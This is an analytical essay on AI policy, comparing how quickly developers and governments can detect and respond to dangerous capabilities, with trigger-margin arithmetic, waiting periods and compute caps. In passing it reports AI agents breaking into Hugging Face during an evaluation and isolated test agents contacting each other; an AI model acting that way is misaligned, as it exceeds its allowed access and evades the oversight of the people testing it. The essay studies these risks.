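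AI research fits the normal-technology view worst, because the developer is the first user of its own model and can put it to work the same day. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on research and development tasks that AI finishes by itself with only broad human supervision, which rose from 1% of the work in March 2026 to 26% in August. Someone who accepts the normal-technology view could reply that limited computing power for experiments slows this work, as old factory buildings once slowed electrification. But monitoring is already struggling to keep up with a doubled pace of progress.

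In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The first model with a new capability is usually expensive and belongs to one of a few companies. Others will eventually reproduce the capability more cheaply, so Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare than try to keep the capability scarce forever.

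*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains what the preparation might involve. People can avoid a harmful use, for instance by making it illegal. They can defend against it, so that an attempt does less damage, or they can remedy the damage afterwards. None of these requires removing the ability from every model.

Project Glasswing served as an adaptation period, and the spike in disclosures suggests that defenders used it. It worked because Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do, chose to restrict it, and gave it to people who could fix software within weeks. Each of those conditions can fail. For instance, the Commerce Department did not explain its June order, so other defenders did not know what to prepare for.

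The interval also has to be longer than the time it takes to build a defence. Four months is enough to fix a lot of software, but the first Covid-19 vaccine took 336 days. Governments would have to start preparing for engineered pathogens before any model could help design one, rather than waiting to react to a measurement.

Relying on an adaptation period also means assuming that the ability is safe with whoever has it first. That was false at OpenAI in July, when a model the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. It is also a poor assumption when the ability is AI research, because the first company with a capable model speeds up its own progress. Outsiders may not even know that the adaptation period has begun.

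### The four cases compared

The times below are judgements based on the evidence above. They would be shorter for a model that acts on its own, since it needs no time to gain access.

| Case | Likely time to harm | Can people reverse it? | Delay in the loop that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Days or weeks after attackers learn of a flaw, and perhaps months after a model can first find it | Partly. Owners can restore systems but can't recover stolen secrets | Acting, because a fix protects only the machines that have it |
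| Biological weapons | Months or years of preparation, then days or weeks once a disease is spreading | No | Measuring, because tests struggle to show how much a model helps a novice and there may be no other warning |
| Open weights | About four months for a closed model's abilities to reach an open one, then the time the particular misuse takes | No, for the release itself | Deciding, because any limit on the model has to come before publication |
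| AI that speeds up AI research | Already under way if METR is right, with at least two months of old progress lost for each month of delay | Partly. Companies can slow down but can't undo discoveries or give back lost time | Measuring, which took 78 of METR's 113 days |

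## Ways to make the loop fast enough

If harm could occur before the response, a company or government can shorten the response loop, trigger it earlier, or slow the growth of capabilities.

### Shortening the loop

In the first invented example, the slowest response took 110 days, including 60 spent waiting for the next test. Continuous measurement would remove nearly all of that wait. It means testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and testing again whenever somebody changes the model or gives it new tools. With frequent tests, some jumps also show up as several smaller increases.

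A company can also eliminate most of the time spent deciding by authorising a response in advance, writing down which result triggers it, who carries it out and who may end it. If the company also measures continuously, the slowest response in the example falls from 110 days to 35, of which 20 are spent measuring.

If OpenAI had agreed in advance to stop any test in which isolated agents made contact, its staff would not have had to work out in June what the agents' messages meant.

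*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends contingency plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. A named person would have the power to withdraw a risky model from use inside the company. Governments can also prepare by choosing auditors and negotiating their access before a crisis.

A faster loop produces more false alarms because it runs tests more often. Suppose a test wrongly reports a dangerous ability 1% of the time. A company that runs it every 60 days would get a false alarm about once in 16 years, while a company that runs it daily would get three or four a year. If each false alarm stopped 100,000 chips for 11 days, those from daily testing would cost about $190 million a year at the earlier rental price.

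A company can cut that cost by making the first response short. If each alarm stops the chips for only an hour while staff run a second test, the false alarms cost about $730,000 a year. If the second test also gives a false alarm 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the first, a false alarm will lead to a long stop about once every 27 years. But if the second test detects only 80% of real dangers, the company will dismiss one real alarm in five.

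Automatic responses make sense when people can easily reverse them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an agreement between the United States and China that would let each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Because a few days of hesitation might be fatal, Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval, but a false alarm would then be a catastrophe in itself.

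### How far below the danger to set the trigger

Even an instant response is too late if a single release takes a model from harmless to dangerous. The remedy is to set the warning threshold some margin below the dangerous level, and simple arithmetic shows how large that margin has to be.

Call the level that triggers a response *L*, and suppose the dangerous level is *m* times higher. In the worst case, a model is just below *L* when a jump multiplies its capability by *J*, which takes it to almost *J* × *L*. Capability then goes on growing while people respond. If it doubles every *D* days and the response takes *R* days, it grows by a further factor of 2^(*R*/*D*). The response is in time if capability is still no higher than the dangerous level:

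*J* × *L* × 2^(*R*/*D*) ≤ *m* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*m* ≥ *J* × 2^(*R*/*D*).

This version assumes that harm begins as soon as a model reaches the dangerous level. If harm instead begins *H* days later, and the response takes longer than *H* days, *R* − *H* replaces *R* in the formula.

The table assumes that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, but that threshold is invented. A doubling time of 129 days is about the pace METR has measured since 2023.

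| Response time | Doubling time | Jump | Margin needed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 129 days | None | 1.7 | 23 hours |
| 100 days | 129 days | 2.5-fold | 4.3 | 9.3 hours |
| 100 days | 64.5 days | 2.5-fold | 7.3 | 5.5 hours |
| 35 days | 129 days | 2.5-fold | 3.0 | 13 hours |
| 35 days | 64.5 days | 2.5-fold | 3.6 | 11 hours |
| Instant | Any | 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 16 hours |

A faster loop is also less sensitive to the pace of progress. When the doubling time halves, a company that needs 100 days to respond has to raise its margin from 4.3 to 7.3, while one that needs 35 days only has to raise it from 3.0 to 3.6.

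The jump of 2.5 is close to the 2.45-fold step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in METR's central estimates. But that step took 73 days, so it includes some ordinary growth, which the formula already counts. Removing that growth reduces the jump to about 1.7 and the margin for a 100-day response to 2.8.

If no jump comes, a large margin may lead a company to restrict a still-harmless model for months. At a steady pace, capability takes about 270 days to grow 4.3-fold, so a company that responds in 100 days will have its restrictions in place 170 days before it needs them.

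The formula also assumes that progress keeps a steady pace during the response, that only one jump occurs, and that people know which level is dangerous. It also requires a capability scale on which multiplication is meaningful, and Lewis doubts that one exists.

Test error can matter more than any of this. The top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, about 5.5 times the central estimate. Guarding against an underestimate that large would raise the margin from a factor of 4.3 to about 24. The trigger would then be a measured horizon of 1.7 hours, which OpenAI's GPT-5 passed in August 2025.

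The biggest weakness is that nobody knows *J* in advance. Suppose a company chooses a margin of 4.3 and capabilities then jump 3.5-fold. The model will reach the dangerous level after 37 days, and the 100-day response will arrive 63 days late. A fivefold jump exceeds the whole margin, so the model would be dangerous from the start.

A company can't tell from past releases how large an allowance is enough. Even after thirteen models in a row without a big jump, the chance of one at the next release could be as high as about 20%, because at that rate a run of thirteen without a jump would happen roughly 5% of the time (0.8^13). The company therefore has to choose which jumps to prepare for and accept the risk of larger ones.

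### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed margin

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing operations. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

The policy's sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests. A model could therefore pass the trigger just after one test, grow almost fourfold in effective compute before the next, and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, the company would then have about 67 days to respond. The design is reasonable provided abilities rise in step with effective compute.

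In 2024 Holden Karnofsky set out the general case for if-then commitments in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, a company must delay development or deployment if the promised safeguards aren't ready. A company could make this commitment even if it disagreed with its critics about how soon the danger would come.

The weak point is the time needed to prepare safeguards. A company can stop a training run in a day, but protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service might take two years. With a doubling time of 129 days and a 2.5-fold jump, a two-year response needs a margin of about 126-fold. No company is likely to start costly security work when its models are that far from danger, so in practice the promise depends on the company's willingness to delay.

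Anthropic loosened its rules in stages. In October 2024, it replaced the buffer with informal estimates and extended the interval for testing gains made after pretraining from three months to six. In February 2026, it rewrote the rules to rely on regular Risk Reports instead, and made its promise to delay depend largely on what its competitors were doing.

Anthropic said that tests often could neither rule out a danger nor prove one, which made them a poor basis for persuading others to act. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and it thought one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone. These are good reasons to doubt the old promise, but delay is still just as necessary when a model is dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready.

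### Waiting periods

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes the ability to judge risk from the ability to hold development back, which he calls "capability restraint" (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, 2026). An if-then commitment needs both, but a rule that slows every new model can work even when people judge the risk badly.

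In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The November sequel proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

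Anthropic's own 14-day experiment for each model has the same purpose. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 as a sign of competitive pressure. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

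*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026) gives the most detailed design. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. The period would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could end the waiting period early for one checkpoint, for example to counter a harmful model already at large.

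The developer could continue training during the wait. If it had to pause, it would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and researchers would accumulate better methods during the pause and use them all at once when training resumed.

A waiting period guarantees testers some time before a company deploys a model. Ninety days would have been enough for METR's 78 days of measurement, but 60 would not. A waiting period doesn't prevent harm during testing, though. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that a waiting period would have allowed.

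Waiting slows research less than one might expect, because staff keep working with the previous model. With a doubling time of 129 days, a model 14 days behind the newest has a time horizon only 7% shorter. The time horizon is 38% shorter at 90 days behind and 77% shorter at nine months, the lag that the AI Futures Project suggests.

Under the nine-month rule, the public would also get a model well before its developer could use it for research, so society would have time to see what the model can do before it helps build its successors.

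### Limits on computing power for research

A government could instead limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company first record every job on its chips. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. Research that helps both safety and capabilities would generally count towards the limit.

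Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Capping capabilities research at 15% would force the company to use most of its research chips for something else. They suggest serving customers and studying safety, so a company could keep earning money from its existing models while it slowed the development of new ones.

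The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would instead limit capabilities research. It would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share, so a company that secretly used that share to improve its models would give its discoveries to its competitors.

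### How much delay these measures buy

The AI Futures Project has used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several of these measures. Gould and Bostock ran the group's model separately.

| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
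| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

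*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". That is fair relative to a competitor's lead, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep looking for better methods and improving existing models, and the next run will benefit from what they find. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

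A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each late model delays work on its successor, so the delays can add up to more than one waiting period.

The figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on generous assumptions. For the 60- to 90-day period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day estimate depends on Anthropic's experiment continuing throughout the period in which AI takes over research. An exemption for small updates would weaken either rule, since a developer could improve its models through many of them.

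The AI Futures model also depends on disputed assumptions about how much AI speeds up research and how much a shortage of chips slows it. Lifland's results and those of Gould and Bostock support the same conclusion, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same group's modelling. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single estimate in days, since an error about the overall pace would affect all the estimates.

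Whether these delays are enough depends on what the time is for. Two months would let testers finish most evaluations, but the AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. Larsen and Dean expect even the year gained from their cap to be too short, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting policy.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher about the 14 days. It compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

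### What should trigger restraint

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that companies should slow down but disagree about what should make companies do so. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to limits on research computing. He is more enthusiastic about blocking the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because companies could then move faster by making their models safer.

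Under such a rule, a company might have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its model won't cause serious harm. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this would restrain companies too late. They should slow down early, just as a driver heading for a cliff should brake early in case the brakes work less well than expected. Blocking dangerous deployments also doesn't stop someone from stealing the recipe for a model before anybody deploys it.

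Westover's second objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The evidence will be ambiguous and companies will press for approval, so auditors may end up officially approving a dangerous model. That might be worse than no approval at all, because it would reassure people.

The judgement would be hard to make. The AI Futures Project, for example, imagines limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42%. Yet no auditor could check from experience whether a company's monthly risk was 1% or 3%, because such a catastrophe can happen only once.

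Still, the same group's earlier proposals described a well-run system of risk limits as the ideal. Such a system could let harmless work continue and require a company to withdraw a model caught misbehaving. A fixed limit on research computing does neither, and it slows progress most while models are relatively weak. Extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

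Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes another trigger, suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposes basing shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers can calculate it with little compute, and it doesn't saturate like a test with a fixed set of tasks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed limiting the intelligence of AI systems, with limits that would change over time.

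Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because each company measures its score on its own private code. He also warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief (2026) reports his reply in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*.

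OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, a gap that would have taken about a year to close at the earlier rate of progress. A trigger based on perplexity would therefore have missed the 2024 jump, as compute thresholds did.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the AI Futures Project currently has the stronger case. Even after METR's assessment, people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and a compute limit can take effect without resolving that disagreement. For misuse, a capability trigger is usually better, because testers can look for a specific ability and the company can withhold a model that has it without slowing everything else.

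Both approaches still require some measurement. Auditors who enforce a compute limit must decide which experiments improve capabilities, and those who enforce Amodei's waiting period must decide which models are significantly more capable. The nine-month rule is simpler because a model's age is easier to establish than its ability, but auditors would still have to recognise when staff were using a newer model for AI research.

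### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival abroad will keep going. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A 90-day waiting period is shorter than either estimate, but a one-year slowdown could use up the whole lead.

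Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason, but favours slowing down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Poor security weakens the objection further, because if a foreign government can steal an American model soon after training ends, finishing that model sooner does little to keep the United States ahead.

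A slowdown may also end badly. If companies keep buying chips while they hold back their research, those chips will be available when the slowdown ends. Forethought examines this problem in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long international agreement. Under that plan, software progress would pause around 2030 while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

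The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. No response loop described so far could keep up with explosions that fast.

The problem is much smaller for a short slowdown. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, a year in which computing power grows 2.6-fold would make a later explosion about twice as fast. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware growth and letting software improve slowly, but acknowledges the serious drawback that better software may depend on models whose reasoning people can't follow. More chips would instead let developers use large models whose reasoning people can read.

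Slowing down also delays any benefits from AI, including the medical treatments Amodei hopes for. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) warns that the loss could be permanent. Much of AI's recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment, and a pause might frighten investors and make development hard to restart.

KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this very unlikely. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little. The investment argument is also weaker against a waiting period or a compute cap than against a pause, because companies could keep selling their existing models. They might still raise less money if investors expected better models later.

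Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. A company could evade a compute cap by labelling capabilities research as safety work, or by paying an outside firm to generate training data. It could evade a waiting period by keeping a checkpoint secret. The fingerprint in annawang's design shows that a checkpoint existed on a given date, but not that staff left it alone or that no other checkpoint exists.

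To enforce a compute cap, auditors would need detailed records of what a company's chips were doing and a right to see them. Anthropic was able to drop METR's planned check of its computing power, so a cap would work only if companies could not refuse such an audit.
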